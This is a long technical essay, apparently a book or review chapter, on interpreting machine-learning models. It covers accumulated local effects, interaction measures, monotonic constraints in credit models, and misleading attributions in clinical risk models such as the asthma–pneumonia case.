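The accumulated curve gets steeper because there are more 70-year-olds in the upper interval. At each blood pressure, it correctly averages the small changes over the people who have that pressure, but a reader could wrongly conclude that each patient's risk rises faster at high pressures. Molnar and colleagues mention critics who object to such unintuitive curves for simple models with joint effects.

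Accumulated local effects also average out opposite responses, so the drug model's curve is still flat. They don't help with the two-valued BMI and waist features either, because the only possible interval runs from one value to the other and creates the same mismatches. *Machine Learning in Epidemiology* (2026) presents the method as an alternative to partial dependence for correlated features, which is its best use, provided the features take many values.

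Heiß, Bögel and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation*, measured how much this matters. They trained models on simulated data and compared the models' effect curves with the same kind of curve drawn from the true formula. In one setting, two features had a correlation of 0.9. For one of these features, boosted trees trained on 1,250 cases gave a mean squared error of 0.28 with partial dependence and 0.016 with accumulated local effects. For a smooth additive model with pairwise terms, the corresponding errors were 0.005 and 0.002. The trees' large partial dependence error was mostly systematic, probably because trees extrapolate poorly to combinations they haven't seen.

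Accumulated local effects need more data, however, because each interval uses only some of the people. When the researchers trained the trees on 1,000 cases and drew the curves from the other 250, the error of the accumulated curve nearly tripled to 0.047, while the error of partial dependence barely changed. They found no sign that using the training data distorted the curves, so they recommend drawing them from that larger set.

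Each of these curves describes a single trained model. Molnar and colleagues trained a random forest, another model made of many decision trees, on 100 simulated cases in which a feature had no real effect. The feature's partial dependence curve changed with the sample used to draw it, and also when they retrained the forest on new data. A patient asking about the clinic's current model needs only that model's curve, but a researcher making a claim about patients in general should retrain the model several times and check that the shape persists.

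### Measuring joint effects

With dozens of features, nobody can inspect every pair by eye. Friedman's H-statistic measures how far a two-feature partial dependence plot differs from the sum of the two single-feature curves. With all the averages shifted to zero, and the sums taken over people,

H² = Σ [PDᵢⱼ − PDᵢ − PDⱼ]² / Σ PDᵢⱼ²

H² is 0 if the two features act separately. It is 1 in the drug model, where both single-feature curves are flat and all the variation is joint. In the blood-pressure example, if the four combinations of age (40 or 70) and pressure (120 or 160) are equally common, H² is only 0.06, even though age triples the effect of blood pressure, because most of the variation in the scores comes from the separate effects of age and pressure.

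The H-statistic covers the whole population and has no sign. Pairwise Shapley interaction values apply to a single prediction. They average the joint part of two features over the sets of other features that may already be present:

Iᵢⱼ = Σ over sets S without i and j of [ |S|! (d − |S| − 2)! / (d − 1)! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S) ]

With only two features, this is the joint part that SHAP splits equally between them. The 70-year-old with a pressure of 160 had attributions of 0.4 for pressure and 0.7 for age. Reporting the joint part separately gives 0.2 for pressure, 0.5 for age and 0.4 for the two together. A model with the same attributions but no joint effect would give 0.4, 0.7 and 0, so the patient can now tell the two models apart.

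An interaction value does not always show how two features combine. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (Oh, 2026) gives an example with two rules that a clinic could use to issue alerts. The OR rule outputs 1 if either of two tests is abnormal, and the AND rule outputs 1 only if both are. Each test is equally likely to be normal (0) or abnormal (1), independently of the other. The example compares a patient with two abnormal tests under the OR rule to a patient with only the first test abnormal under the AND rule.

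| | OR at (1, 1) | AND at (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Average output, neither test known | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| First test known | 1 | 0.5 |
| Second test known | 1 | 0 |
| Both known | 1 | 0 |
| Interaction value | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| SHAP for the first test | +0.125 | +0.125 |
| SHAP for the second test | +0.125 | −0.375 |

The interaction value is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0.75 = −0.25 for OR and 0 − 0.5 − 0 + 0.25 = −0.25 for AND. The first test's attribution is also the same in both cases, so only the second test's attribution distinguishes them. The first test makes no difference in either case, but under the OR rule this is because the second test is enough to trigger the alert, while under the AND rule it is because the second test prevents it.

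### Labelling how a feature acts

Oh proposes labelling each feature by how it acts in a given prediction. The method runs the model on four inputs for each feature and each person drawn from the background data:

- the patient as they are;
- the patient with this feature's value taken from the background person;
- the background person with this feature's value taken from the patient;
- the background person as they are.

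Subtracting the second output from the first gives the feature's effect in context, alongside the patient's other features. Subtracting the fourth from the third gives its standalone effect. The second minus the fourth is the effect of the patient's other features without this one. Oh averages these effects over 100 or 200 background people and calls the in-context effect minus the standalone effect the interaction part. The labels are:

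- **inactive**, if the standalone and in-context effects are both negligible;
- **standalone**, if they are about equal;
- **reversed**, if they have opposite signs;
- **amplified**, if the effect is larger in context;
- **redundant**, if the effect is smaller in context and the other features alone reproduce at least half of what was lost;
- **gated**, if the effect is smaller in context and they don't.

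By default, "negligible" means less than a tenth of the output's standard deviation.

In both alert examples, the first test has a standalone effect of 0.25 and an in-context effect of 0. The second test's effect is +0.25 under the OR rule and −0.25 under the AND rule, so the first test is redundant in the OR case and gated in the AND case.

Oh tested how well the method finds joint effects by training models on simulated data in which the interacting pairs of features were known. For each prediction, Oh ranked the pairs by strength and calculated the share of true pairs among the top k, where k is the number of true pairs. The share was 0.86 to 0.91, depending on the type of model, compared with 0.91 to 0.95 for dedicated interaction values. When Oh averaged the scores over many predictions, both approaches ranked all the true pairs first. The H-statistic did so for random forests but found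 only 54% of the true pairs for boosted trees and 15% for neural networks. One likely reason is that H² measures what share of a pair's effect is joint, so a pair that barely affects the output can still score highly.

The labels were more useful for identifying how features act. They were right in 74% of redundant cases and 76% of gated ones, while a rule that used only the signs and sizes of a feature's own value and its interaction value got all of these cases wrong. But Oh also applied the labelling rules to Shapley values, using the combined attribution of the other features, and this worked about as well. The information can therefore be recovered from a full set of Shapley values and interaction values, but not from one feature's score.

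Oh compared pairs of attributions that had the same sign and differed by at most 10%, using real data on wine, insurance, bicycle rentals and California house prices. Depending on the data set, 45% to 57% of these pairs had different labels. For example, alcohol had SHAP values of 0.170 and 0.175 in two wines, but its effect was labelled standalone in one and amplified in the other. The comparison left out inactive features and uncertain labels, so it covers only about a quarter of the attributions. Many of the pairs were made up of attributions for different features. Among pairs for the same feature, 36% had different labels.

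In the insurance model, which predicts medical charges, smoking had a standalone effect of about $18,800 for smokers. The interaction part averaged +$7,198 for smokers with a BMI of 30 or more and −$8,804 for those with a BMI below 30. Together, the two parts raise the prediction by roughly $26,000 in the heavier group and $10,000 in the lighter one, so smoking increases predicted charges in both groups even though the interaction part is negative in the lighter one. As a check, Oh switched each person's smoking status and reran the model. The resulting changes in the predictions had a correlation of 0.96 with the in-context effects.

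The labels don't show which way to change a feature, so a reader still needs the individual curve for that. The patients with BMIs of 17 and 33 would both get "standalone" with an effect of +0.32. In the drug model, the drug would be "amplified" for both carriers and non-carriers, though its in-context effects are +1 and −1. Oh didn't test whether the labels help people make better decisions.

### Models with visible curves

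A developer can avoid much of this work by choosing a model whose curves are part of its formula. A generalized additive model has the form

score = constant + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

where the training data determine the shape of each curve. For a yes/no outcome, the score is usually the log-odds. An explainable boosting machine is a version that builds the curves from many small decision trees, so they can include sudden jumps. It can also include pairwise terms such as f₁₂(x₁, x₂), which developers usually display as heat maps.

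In a model without pairwise terms, the curves show exactly how every patient's score responds to any change in a feature, so a non-monotonic effect is visible immediately. But such a model can't represent the drug example. Its best fit would be two flat curves and a score of 0 for everyone. Adding a single pairwise term would let it reproduce the scores exactly.

Pairwise terms make the curves harder to use. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) gives an example from a model of hourly bicycle rentals, where the effect of the hour was spread over one curve and seven heat maps. On working days, moving from 8 am to 10 am lowered the predicted rentals by between 257 and 430 in the middle 90% of cases. No single plot shows the exact change for a given day, but a reader can find it by adding up the eight terms.

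The study proposes giving a feature several curves instead, each for a stated condition, such as one curve for the hour on working days and another on days off. In an online test, 25 participants correctly answered 54% of questions about changes in the hour with these curves, and 34% with a main curve and heat maps. Everyone saw the two formats in the same order, so practice may have affected the result.

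How an effect is divided between single curves and pairwise terms is also partly a matter of convention. The score of 1.1 for the 70-year-old with a pressure of 160 was 0.2 + 0.5 + 0.4 when measured from a 40-year-old with a pressure of 120, and the joint part was 0.4. Measured from the average of the four combinations, the same score is 0.45 + 0.2 + 0.35 + 0.1, and the joint part is only 0.1. Both versions give the same predictions for everyone. Tan and colleagues cite a study of intensive-care records in which the curve for blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function, changed substantially when researchers moved effects out of the pairwise terms and into the single curves. Developers should therefore say how they centred the terms.

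Correlated features add another ambiguity. If BMI and waist were perfectly correlated across patients, a model could put their combined effect in the BMI curve, put it in the waist curve, or split it between them, without changing any real patient's prediction. The curves show exactly what the trained model does, but another equally accurate model could have different curves. As with Tan and colleagues' two temperature features, a clear curve doesn't prove that the feature itself matters in the world.

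The study of conditional curves also compared accuracy on 24 real data sets. XGBoost, a widely used version of boosted trees, beat the plain additive model on 12 of the 14 data sets with numerical outcomes, but on only 5 of the 10 with categorical outcomes. Where XGBoost was more accurate, conditional curves closed a median of 37% of the gap for numerical outcomes and 31% for categorical ones. Explainable boosting machines with pairwise terms matched or beat conditional curves on 23 of the 24 data sets, but pairwise terms miss joint effects of three or more features. In a simulated example where three features acted together, pairwise terms accounted for 71% of the variation in the outcome, while conditional curves accounted for 99%.

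These results suggest that models with visible curves often lose little accuracy in classification and somewhat more in predicting amounts. Molnar and colleagues cite earlier studies in which simple models performed competitively in credit scoring and in predicting heart disease. They recommend starting with a simple model and using a complex one only if the gain in accuracy is large enough to matter. That is sensible advice for a clinic or lender that has to explain individual predictions, since it can easily measure the loss in accuracy on its own data.

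### Checking one prediction

Anyone who can run the model can check an attribution in four steps:

1. Choose the features with the largest attributions, and any that the person might want to change even if their attributions are small.
2. Sweep each one over realistic values, in both directions from the person's own, with everything else fixed. Note where the output turns or crosses a cut-off.
3. Repeat each sweep with its likely partners set to other realistic values. Interaction values, or a doctor's or lender's knowledge, can suggest which partners to try.
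4. Report the results with the output scale, the values used and the baseline behind any attributions.

The third step matters because a sweep of one feature can be flat even when that feature matters in combination with others. For the patient with two abnormal tests under the OR rule, changing either test alone leaves the alert in place. Sweeping the first test again with the second set to normal shows that changing both removes the alert. Features that normally change together, such as BMI and waist, also need to be swept together, so that the model isn't judged on people who couldn't exist. A short list of sweeps can still miss responses that appear only when three features change at once or that fall between the values tried.

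Suppose the clinic's score adds the BMI term to the term from the blood-pressure and age example, and a 70-year-old has a pressure of 160 and a BMI of 29. In the BMI sweep, the score is 0.16 lower at 25 and 0.48 higher at 33 than at 29. In the blood-pressure sweep, it falls by 0.6 at 120. With the age set to 40, the BMI results stay the same, but the drop from lower blood pressure shrinks to 0.2. The report could tell the patient how much reaching a BMI of 25 or a pressure of 120 would lower the score, and that the blood-pressure figure depends on age. If it also gives the SHAP value of −0.16 for BMI, it should state that this value compares the patient's BMI contribution with the clinic's average.

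## Does forcing a model to be monotonic make its attributions safe to read?

Checking a prediction by sweeping its features requires access to the model, which patients and loan applicants rarely have. A developer can answer one of their questions in advance by forcing the model to respond to a feature in only one direction. A model f is non-decreasing in feature i if

xᵢ ≤ xᵢ* implies f(xᵢ, other features) ≤ f(xᵢ*, other features)

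whatever values the other features take. A monotonic constraint is a restriction on training that guarantees this, or guarantees the reverse for a feature that should only ever lower the output. A lender might require, for example, that an extra missed payment never lowers the predicted risk of default.

Lenders use such constraints partly because supervisors expect risk models to be conceptually sound and explainable, as Tan (2026) explains in *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility*. A monotonic relationship is a standard way to meet that expectation, although supervisory guidance doesn't require one for every input. Chen (2023), in *Can I Trust the Explanations?*, also says it would be unfair to give an applicant a better score than an otherwise identical one who has missed fewer payments.

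### Constraining trees and networks

With boosted trees, the developer gives each feature a sign. In the example from XGBoost's documentation page *Monotonic Constraints*, the setting (1, −1) makes the output rise with the first feature and fall with the second. A 0 leaves a feature unconstrained. While building a tree, the program rejects any split on a constrained feature that would give the wrong side the higher prediction. It also bounds the predictions further down each branch so later splits can't undo the order. A sum of non-decreasing trees is non-decreasing, so the guarantee holds for the whole model.

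Rejecting splits to enforce a monotonic constraint can make trees shallower than they need to be. In *A better method to enforce monotonic constraints in regression and classification trees*, Auguste, Smirnov and Malory (2020) reduced the prediction error of LightGBM, another boosting program, by choosing splits differently under the same constraints. Some of the accuracy lost under a constraint can therefore be due to how the software enforces it.

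In a neural network, each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up and passes the result through a fixed function called an activation. If no weight is negative and no activation falls as its input rises, the network's output can't fall when an input rises. Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025), in *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, explain that the ReLU activation, which replaces negative numbers with zero, produces only convex curves when the weights are non-negative. The slope of a convex curve never decreases, so such a network couldn't learn that a first missed payment matters more than a fifth. They also prove that a four-layer network with non-negative weights can approximate any monotonic function if its layers alternate between activations that level off for low inputs and activations that level off for high inputs. A ReLU network can do this too if its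 weights are all non-positive.

A looser approach penalises slopes in the wrong direction during training. For example, *Monotonicity for AI ethics and society*, a 2023 study of additive networks, sums max(0, −slope)² over the training cases. But these penalties act only where there are data, and Sartor and colleagues warn that the constraint may fail elsewhere. Guaranteeing monotonicity for every applicant therefore requires building the constraint into the model.

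### Direction without size

An applicant who knows that the lender has constrained the model to be monotonic in credit utilisation knows the direction of utilisation's effect without looking at the attribution. Of the two earlier models that both gave utilisation a SHAP value of +2, only model A is still possible.

Even in a monotonic model, an attribution's sign doesn't show the direction of the feature's effect. With a single baseline and a non-decreasing model, baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients can't give a feature a negative score if its value is above the baseline, or a positive score if it is below. The sign therefore mostly shows which side of the baseline the person's value is on, as it does for SHAP in a linear model.

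*Fixing a Model That Learned Worse Cancer Means Lower Risk* (Abbas, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that predicts whether bladder cancer will return, constrained so that a higher tumour stage can never lower its prediction. For one patient with the lowest stage in the data, stage still had an attribution of −0.3 percentage points. A reader who took the minus sign to mean that a higher stage lowers the predicted risk would be wrong.

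The constraint also doesn't show whether a small change in utilisation would change the score. Suppose model C's score rises by 0.25 per percentage point of utilisation up to 40% and is flat after that. At utilisations of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, its scores are −7.5, −2.5, 0, 0 and 0. The average is −2, so the SHAP value at 50% is +2, as in model A. Both models satisfy the constraint, but cutting utilisation from 50% to 45% lowers the score by 0.5 in A and doesn't change it in C.

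Joint effects cause the same difficulty. The AND and OR rules for clinical alerts are both monotonic, since an extra abnormal test never removes an alert. So is a rule that simply adds half a point for each abnormal test. For a patient with two abnormal tests and a baseline with none, all three give the same attributions:

| Rule | Baseline Shapley for each test | Change in output if one test becomes normal |
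|---|---|---|
| AND | +½ | −1 |
| OR | +½ | 0 |
| Half a point per test | +½ | −½ |

### Demand monotonicity

Chen asks whether a monotonic model's attributions are themselves monotonic, and sets out several axioms they might satisfy. The best known, demand monotonicity, comes from research on sharing costs among people who demand different amounts of a service. It requires that if the model's output never falls as a feature rises, then raising that feature for a given person, with the baseline and everything else fixed, does not lower the feature's attribution.

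Baseline Shapley satisfies the axiom. The attribution is a weighted sum of terms v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), where features in the set take the person's values and the rest take baseline values. To prove that the axiom holds, we raise xᵢ by c.

- v(S) stays the same, because feature i is at its baseline value there.
- v(S ∪ {i}) changes by f(xᵢ + c, …) − f(xᵢ, …), which is at least zero because the model is non-decreasing.
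- The weights are positive, so the sum can't fall.

Sundararajan and Najmi point out that averaging over many baselines preserves the property. SHAP with independent replacement therefore has it too.

Attributions computed by conditioning on feature values can fall when a feature rises, even if the model is monotonic. In one example, f = 100x + y and the population is split equally among the combinations (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Raising y from 0 to 1 for a person with x = 1 raises the output from 100 to 101 but lowers the attribution for y from +16.1 to −7.9. This happens because y = 0 occurs only with x = 1 in this population, so the attribution for a low y includes some of the effect of a high x.

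Integrated Gradients also fails. Chen repeats a counterexample from the cost-sharing literature, f = x₁x₂ / (x₁ + x₂), with a baseline of zero for both features and an output of 0 there. The slope in x₁ is x₂² / (x₁ + x₂)², which is constant along any straight line from the baseline, so

IG₁ = x₁x₂² / (x₁ + x₂)²

With x₂ fixed at 1, raising x₁ from 1 to 3 has these effects:

| | x₁ = 1 | x₁ = 3 |
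|---|---|---|
| Output | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Integrated Gradients for x₁ | 0.25 | 0.1875 |
| Integrated Gradients for x₂ | 0.25 | 0.5625 |
| Baseline Shapley for each feature | 0.25 | 0.375 |

Only x₁ has increased, yet its attribution falls while that of x₂ more than doubles. This is because the line from the baseline now runs through different points. The slope in x₁ was ¼ everywhere on the old line and is 1/16 on the new one.

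This may not be a fault. Chen argues that demand monotonicity is not always desirable, because an attribution averages over the whole path from the baseline rather than measuring the latest change. For example, a risk score may have a ceiling that an applicant can reach through minor delinquencies alone. After that, serious delinquencies add nothing, so one could argue for spreading the credit more evenly, even if that lowers the share of the serious ones.

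The counterexample partly supports this view. When x₁ is 3 and x₂ is 1, the output is nine times as sensitive to x₂ as to x₁, and the Integrated Gradients attributions reflect the shift. Chen suggests using the person's earlier values as the baseline to see what the latest change did. With that baseline, neither method can give the feature that rose a negative score.

The axiom is more useful when people compare attributions across cases. *Shapley in Context* (2026) applies it to the tone of financial statements, where "strong" should get a larger positive score than "stable". Even then, an attribution that rises as expected doesn't prove that the model is monotonic. Chen trained an ordinary neural network on credit data and added one more payment that was 30 to 59 days late to an applicant's record. The predicted probability of default fell by 0.015, but the baseline Shapley value for such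 payments rose. The Integrated Gradients score did fall, but that can also happen in a monotonic model. Comparing the two predictions revealed the fault directly.

### Serious and less serious delinquencies

Lenders also want some features to count for more than others. A payment that is 60 days late is worse than one that is 30 days late. Chen calls a model strongly pairwise monotonic if one more of the more serious late payments raises the risk score at least as much as one more of the less serious ones, however many of each the borrower already has. The corresponding axiom for attributions requires the average credit per late payment, which is the feature's attribution divided by its distance from the baseline, to be at least as large for the more serious kind.

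Integrated Gradients always satisfies this axiom. Dividing a feature's score by its distance from the baseline gives the feature's average slope along the straight line from the baseline to the input. At every point on that line, the slope for the serious kind is at least as large as the slope for the other feature, so its average is too.

Baseline Shapley can fail. In Chen's example, the risk score is log(1 + 10x₁ + 9x₂), where x₁ can stand for the number of 60-day delinquencies and x₂ for the number of 30-day ones. The applicant has four 60-day delinquencies and one 30-day delinquency, and the baseline has none of either.

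| | Each 60-day delinquency | The 30-day delinquency |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline Shapley | 0.67 | 1.25 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Drop in score if one is removed | 0.22 | 0.20 |

The logarithm rises steeply at first and then flattens. Baseline Shapley adds the four 60-day delinquencies all at once, so the single 30-day delinquency comes first in half the orders and last in the other half. It adds 2.30 when it comes first, where the curve is steepest, and 0.20 when it comes last, for an average of 1.25. An applicant could easily conclude that shorter delays do more damage.

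Integrated Gradients gets the order right, but its attributions are more than three times the drop from removing one delinquency. Both methods average over the steep part of the curve, though the applicant is well past it.

Chen found the same reversal in a trained network that was constrained to respect the order of the delinquencies. For applicants with two payments at least 90 days late and one that was 60 to 89 days late, baseline Shapley assigned more credit per delinquency to the less serious kind, but Integrated Gradients did not. Integrated Gradients is therefore a useful test, because if its averages are in the wrong order, the model must violate the required order somewhere.

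A lender can avoid ranking the delinquencies by reporting them together, which *Why Groups Matter* (2024) recommends for related features. If the Shapley formula treats all late payments as one player, the earlier proof applies to the group, so another late payment of any kind can't lower the group's score. The applicant can't see which kind of late payment mattered more, but also isn't shown them in the wrong order.

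### When the true effect changes direction

All these guarantees describe the model. If the true effect is non-monotonic, a monotonic constraint makes the model easier to read by making it misrepresent that effect. In the BMI example, the true contributions to risk are 0.64, 0.16, 0, 0.16 and 0.64. If the clinic requires that predicted risk never fall as BMI rises, the model cannot reproduce the initial drop from 0.64 to 0.

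The non-decreasing curve with the smallest squared error can be found by averaging neighbouring values whenever they are in the wrong order. The first two values average 0.40, which is above the third, so the third is included and the average falls to 0.27. That is still above the fourth, and including it lowers the average to 0.24. The next value, 0.64, is higher, so the averaging stops there.

| BMI | True contribution | Constrained contribution | SHAP, true curve | SHAP, constrained curve |
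|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 0.64 | 0.24 | +0.32 | −0.08 |
| 21 | 0.16 | 0.24 | −0.16 | −0.08 |
| 25 | 0 | 0.24 | −0.32 | −0.08 |
| 29 | 0.16 | 0.24 | −0.16 | −0.08 |
| 33 | 0.64 | 0.64 | +0.32 | +0.32 |

The model understates the underweight patient's risk by 0.40, and their attribution changes from positive to negative. Gaining weight would lower this patient's true risk, but the model predicts no benefit from it. The obese patient's prediction and attribution are unchanged, so they give no sign that anything is wrong.

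Overall accuracy may not reveal the problem either. With equal numbers of patients at each BMI value, the constrained curve accounts for only 36% of the variation in risk. If only 4% of patients are underweight and the rest are spread evenly over the other four values, it accounts for 76%, even though its error for the underweight patients grows to 0.52.

A constraint can also erase a joint effect. In the drug example, the drug raised the risk score for carriers of a gene variant and lowered it for everyone else. A developer who believed the drug was safe might require that taking it never raises the score. The best fit would leave non-carriers' scores unchanged and give every carrier a score of 0, with or without the drug. The model would no longer capture the harm to carriers, so no explanation of the model could reveal it.

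Koklev (2025), in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, advises lenders not to constrain features such as age, which often have U-shaped effects, unless plots of the model support a single direction. Another option is to split the feature at its turning point. The clinic could replace BMI with two features, units below 25 and units above 25, and require risk to rise with each. This would fit the true curve exactly and keep the direction of each feature's effect known, but the clinic has to know where the curve turns.

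### Measured costs

Koklev compared constrained and unconstrained boosted trees on five public credit data sets, using three programs. The main measure was AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter.

| Data set | Cases | Constrained features | Average relative loss in AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club | about 1,050,000 | 3 of 8 | 0.1% |
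| Give Me Some Credit | 150,000 | 6 of 10 | 0.2% |
| Taiwan credit cards | 30,000 | 9 of 23 | 1.1% |
| German credit | 1,000 | 4 of 20 | 0.3% |
| Polish bankruptcies | about 10,500 | 41 of 64 | 2.4% |

The Polish models' AUC dropped only slightly, but their Brier score, the average squared error of the predicted probabilities, got 12.9% worse. A lender that uses the probabilities to set prices would notice this more than the drop in AUC.

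These losses come from carefully chosen constraints, since Koklev left features with ambiguous effects unconstrained. When Koklev deliberately reversed the constraints in XGBoost, the AUC loss averaged 8.6% and reached 21.2% on Give Me Some Credit. On the Polish data, the loss with reversed constraints was only 1.6 times as large as with the original ones, so some of the 41 assumed directions may be wrong there. However, Koklev attributes the large loss on this dataset mainly to constraining so many features with so little data.

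Health studies have found almost no loss of accuracy from monotonic constraints. Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025), in *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, predicted ten-year survival for 85,432 people treated for prostate cancer. They surveyed five clinicians and constrained nine features, including age and tumour stage. AUC was 0.77 with and without the constraints. With only 100 or 200 training cases, the constrained models were more accurate, presumably because the constraints kept them from fitting noise.

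In the bladder cancer study, AUC was 0.723 with seven constraints and 0.718 without, a difference well within what chance could produce. But the two models behaved very differently. When Abbas and colleagues raised a patient's tumour stage by one level in the unconstrained model, the predicted risk of recurrence fell in 74% of cases. In the data, too, cancer returned in 45% of patients with the lowest stage and 28% of those with the next. The most likely reason is that doctors treated advanced tumours more aggressively, though the trial couldn't test this.

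They report that SHAP failed to reveal the reversal. That is true of the usual importance ranking, which ignores signs. But a plot of stage's SHAP values against stage would have shown it, because the correlation between the two was −0.85 in the unconstrained model and +0.88 in the constrained one.

Even in the constrained model, SHAP values moved against the constraint in up to 10.8% of cases, depending on the feature. With independent replacement, raising one patient's value for a feature can't move that feature's SHAP value in the wrong direction. The exceptions probably come from software that treats absent features differently, or from comparing different patients.

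The constraint flattened the effect of tumour stage, which ran in the opposite direction, as it had with the underweight patients, but it didn't make the model predict higher risk for advanced tumours. Stage dropped to 17th of 18 features in importance, and the model made up the lost accuracy from features without constraints. Abbas and colleagues consider a model with no stage effect safer than one with a reversed effect, since the reversed pattern may not hold at a clinic that treats patients differently. That seems right, but a patient who sees a near-zero attribution for stage could conclude that stage doesn't matter for recurrence, when the constraint has only prevented the model from using a misleading pattern in the data.

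## How far can attributions be trusted in health-risk models?

Treatment is a common cause of misleading curves in health data, and it probably made a higher tumour stage look safer in the bladder cancer records. But many non-monotonic effects are real, because too little of something can harm the body as well as too much.

### Risks with a lowest point

BMI is a well-documented example of a non-monotonic effect. In *Body Mass Index and Risks of More Than 40 Cause‐Specific Mortality* (2026), a study of Chinese women, the risk of death was lowest at a BMI of about 23.5. Women below 18.5 died before the age of 70 at 1.91 times the rate of women between 22.5 and 23.9. Above 23.5, each five extra units was associated with only a 6% higher rate of early death, which could be due to chance. These figures hold waist size constant, so they leave out any harm from obesity that is reflected in a larger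 waist. Excluding women who were already ill, or who died within five years, weakened the link with low BMI only slightly, so weight loss from existing illness probably doesn't explain all of it.

The BMI at which mortality is lowest differs between populations. Cois (2025), in *Body mass index and mortality in a nationally representative cohort*, followed 10,917 South African adults and found the lowest mortality at BMIs of 30 to 35. Among Swedish patients with a completely blocked coronary artery, mortality was lowest at a BMI of 32 (*Impact of diabetes mellitus and body mass index on long-term survival*, 2025). For someone with a BMI of 30, a model trained on the Swedish patients would predict that losing weight raises risk, while one trained on the Chinese women would predict that it lowers risk slightly.

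The effect of BMI also depends on other features. In a Korean national cohort, *Refined obesity, smoking exposure, and lipid metrics in mortality risk assessment* (2026) compares underweight people with people of normal weight, none of whom had abdominal obesity. The hazard ratio for being underweight was 2.42 among people under 60 and 1.79 among those aged 60 or over.

Even without SHAP, a single number can hide a non-monotonic effect. *Joint effects of severe obesity and inflammation on mortality* (2026) analyzes in-hospital deaths among 5,010 heart attack patients in two ways. When the model uses a linear term for BMI, the hazard rises 4% with each extra unit. When the patients are divided into four BMI groups, the hazard halves from normal weight to overweight and rises again in severe obesity.

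| BMI | Patients | Hazard ratio | SHAP value in the grouped model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18.5–24.9 | 1,912 | 1 | +0.37 |
| 25.0–29.9 | 2,060 | 0.50 | −0.33 |
| 30.0–34.9 | 715 | 0.45 | −0.43 |
| 35 or more | 323 | 1.69 | +0.89 |

If the model outputs the logarithm of the hazard, the SHAP values can be calculated from the hazard ratios and group sizes. The grouped model gives a patient with a BMI of 22 a value of +0.37. The straight-line model would give the same patient about −0.20, assuming an average BMI of about 27. Each value is correct for its own model, but the grouped model describes these patients better. Neither value shows that a thin patient should gain weight after a heart attack, because the thin patients may already have been frailer.

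Blood chemistry shows similar patterns. *Association between uric acid to albumin ratio and all-cause mortality* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2025) found a U-shaped link between this ratio and death in data on more than 52,000 US adults, with the turning point at a lower ratio for women than for men. *Associations of serum sodium, potassium and chloride levels* (2025) suggests an even stronger joint effect among people with depression. Among those below the poverty line, the quarter with the highest sodium died at about half the rate of the quarter with the lowest, but among those with more than three times the poverty-line income, the highest quarter died at 2.6 times the rate of the lowest. However, the researchers tested at least six characteristics this way, including income, and six tests would produce a result this strong by chance about one time in five.

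Whether high or low blood pressure is dangerous depends on the patients. High pressure is the usual concern in the general population. Among people hospitalized with pneumonia, however, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) found in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that very low diastolic pressure, between 20 and 50, could raise the log-odds of death by up to one point, more than doubling the odds.

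### Asthma and pneumonia

The history of that pneumonia model goes back to the mid-1990s, when a large US project tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one data set, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

Another program in the project, which produced readable rules, learned that pneumonia patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying. The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than average. But a hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have withheld the care that lowered their risk.

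The project chose logistic regression for use on patients. The regression model had learned the same pattern about asthma, but a developer could correct it by changing one coefficient. According to Caruana and colleagues, the team could also have corrected how the neural networks treated asthma, but they worried that the networks might have learned other patterns of this kind that nobody had noticed.

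Caruana and colleagues returned to the data with an additive model that had visible curves and ten pairwise terms. Its AUC on 4,352 test patients was 0.857, slightly higher than those of the other methods they tried. It again assigned lower risk to patients with asthma, and also to those with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. The researchers suspected the same cause, since such patients may seek care earlier and get more of it.

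An attribution for asthma can't reveal the problem. Suppose, hypothetically, that 11% of patients without asthma die under ordinary care. Patients with asthma would die at a rate of 18% under ordinary care, but all of them get intensive care and only 9% die. An accurate model predicts a 9% risk for patients with asthma and 11% for the rest. Asthma therefore lowers the predicted log-odds of death by 0.22, and if a tenth of patients have asthma, SHAP gives it a value of −0.20 for each of them.

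Suppose instead that asthma really did protect people, so that 9% would die under ordinary care. The records would contain the same deaths, so the model and the attribution would be the same. The two situations differ only in what would happen to patients with asthma who didn't get intensive care, and the data contain no such patients. Adding intensive care to the model as a feature wouldn't help, because every patient with asthma would have the same value for it.

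Changing the input and running the model again also fails here, although it would settle a loan applicant's question about the lender's score. The test would correctly show that removing asthma raises the model's predicted risk, but using that result to decide admissions would be dangerous.

Still, a signed attribution would have been useful here. Asthma is either present or absent, and doctors know which way its effect should go, so they would have seen from a score of −0.20 that something was wrong. The usual importance ranking would have helped much less, because one patient in ten has asthma, so asthma's mean absolute SHAP value is only 0.04.

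Whether the model needs repair depends on its purpose. In his slides *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (2022), Caruana says the original model is correct for health insurers, who want to know how many patients will die under the care they usually get. A doctor deciding whether to give that care needs to know the patient's risk without it.

### Dips and jumps caused by treatment

Doctors often start a treatment when a measurement passes a round number. In *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of such decisions in risk curves. They trained additive models on the pneumonia data and on three versions of MIMIC, a collection of about three decades of intensive-care records from one US hospital.

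In the curve for blood sodium, for example, predicted risk is low between 135 and 145 milliequivalents per litre and rises on both sides, as doctors would expect. But it falls again above 150, and patients above 155 have a lower predicted risk than patients at 145. This drop coincides with greater use of water and electrolyte replacement, and it appears in all three versions of MIMIC.

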